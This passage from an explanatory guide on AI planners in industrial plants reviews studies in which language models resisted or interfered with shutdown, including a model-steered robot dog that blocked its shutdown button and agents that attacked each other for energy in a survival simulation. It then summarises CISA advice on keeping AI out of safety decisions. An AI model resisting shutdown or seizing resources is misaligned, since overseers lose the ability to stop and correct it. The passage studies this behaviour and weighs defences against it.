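The largest study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), gave thirteen models a simple task that a shutdown would interrupt. In more than 100,000 trials, several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown to finish the task. Some did so in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. The rates varied greatly between models and with the wording. Models were also more likely to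 obey the instruction in the user's message than in the system prompt, where developers put standing orders and an engineer would naturally put a shutdown rule.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophy paper, argues that most of the results for the other twelve models might well count as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown. It also questions whether resistance in some tests supports the much stronger claim that future systems will resist shutdown when their actions would lead to catastrophe.

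Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the behaviour in a similar test. A model had to work through maths problems and learned partway that its next request would shut it down. The team ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version:

| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| It may receive a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
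| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

Anything except immediate compliance counted as a failure, even if the model only looked around briefly before complying. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown once the instructions gave it priority. The team concluded that the models had been given conflicting instructions without a clear order of priority. In 89% of the failures in the second version, Gemini's written reasoning included discussion of whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

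Google DeepMind does not claim that its wording would work elsewhere. Palisade Research, which first reported the behaviour, had written clearer instructions that reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. In DeepMind's own test, those instructions worked less well than DeepMind's. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%.

A critic in the online discussion of the post suggested instead that the models had worked out that a shutdown would stop them from finishing, and that the clearer instruction outweighed this reasoning without removing it. The critic added that developers could hardly write such an instruction for every unwanted sub-goal. A respondent from the research side accepted that an unfinished task can give a model a reason to avoid a shutdown, but saw no evidence here of a general tendency to stay on.

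They agree that the behaviour disappeared when the stop no longer conflicted with the task. An unfinished task works like the chiller's penalty for lost production, and a plant engineer can remove the conflict by writing tasks so that stopping on request counts as a correct result.

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports tests of a robot dog that a language model steered around a room. When the model saw somebody press the shutdown button, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it in simulation. With only 10 physical trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so they show little more than that the behaviour can occur on a physical robot. An emergency stop connected to the motors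 by its own circuit would work regardless of what the model did.

Evidence on resource-seeking is more limited. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed models in a simulated world where agents die when their energy runs out. In one test, two agents had little energy and no source of more. GPT-4o attacked the other agent for its energy in 83% of trials and two Gemini models did so in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. Describing the situation as a game cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 17%.

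In another test, the models were told to fetch treasure. When the path crossed a lethal zone, three models that had always complied did so only a third of the time, while three others still always complied. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on large amounts of text gives models survival habits. However, the rates are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests about six trials per model. The simulation also offered attack as an action, and an owner might prefer a robot that declines to destroy itself for a minor task. The results are weak evidence about whether a planner would hoard cold water, and the tank's limits would stop it in any case.

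Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of AI systems available up to mid-2025. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The rating rests on two studies that staged an acute crisis, and role-playing and instruction-following could also explain their results. Neither tested slower behaviour, such as gathering resources or acting early to prevent a later shutdown, which is the kind an engineer would find hardest to spot in a plant.

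The behaviour in all these tests depended on the model and the exact wording, and a supplier can change either in a software update. The owner should repeat any shutdown test after each update, and should always make sure the stop works whatever the planner does.

### Official guidance for plants

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives plant owners voluntary advice on these questions. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the document with eight other agencies from the United States and six other countries.

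The document advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants, because they can be unreliable and invent false information. RoboGuard's first stage makes such a decision when its language model works out what the safety rules require. Under this advice, a similar checker could add protection to the chiller plant but could not replace the clamp or the trip.

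CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system and the AI system has no persistent connection back into the plant. They also advise owners to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, since problems can escalate before operators notice them. In the conference-hall example, the planner would then send the first three steps to an operator as recommendations to approve. This safeguard depends on the operator's attention, and in the same guidance they warn that people who rely on AI may miss safety information and lose the skill to run the plant by hand.

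Other recommendations match methods described earlier, such as setting thresholds for returning to conventional automation and planning how to bypass a failed AI system. Owners should also log the AI system's actions under an identity separate from any person's or machine's, so that investigators can tell who or what rescheduled an inspection.

According to the document, language models are likely to work mainly in business networks, away from the equipment. That keeps them off the chiller's controls, but a maintenance calendar is often a business record, so a planner could follow the recommended separation exactly and still postpone the trip test. The owner therefore has to protect the calendar as part of the safety system.
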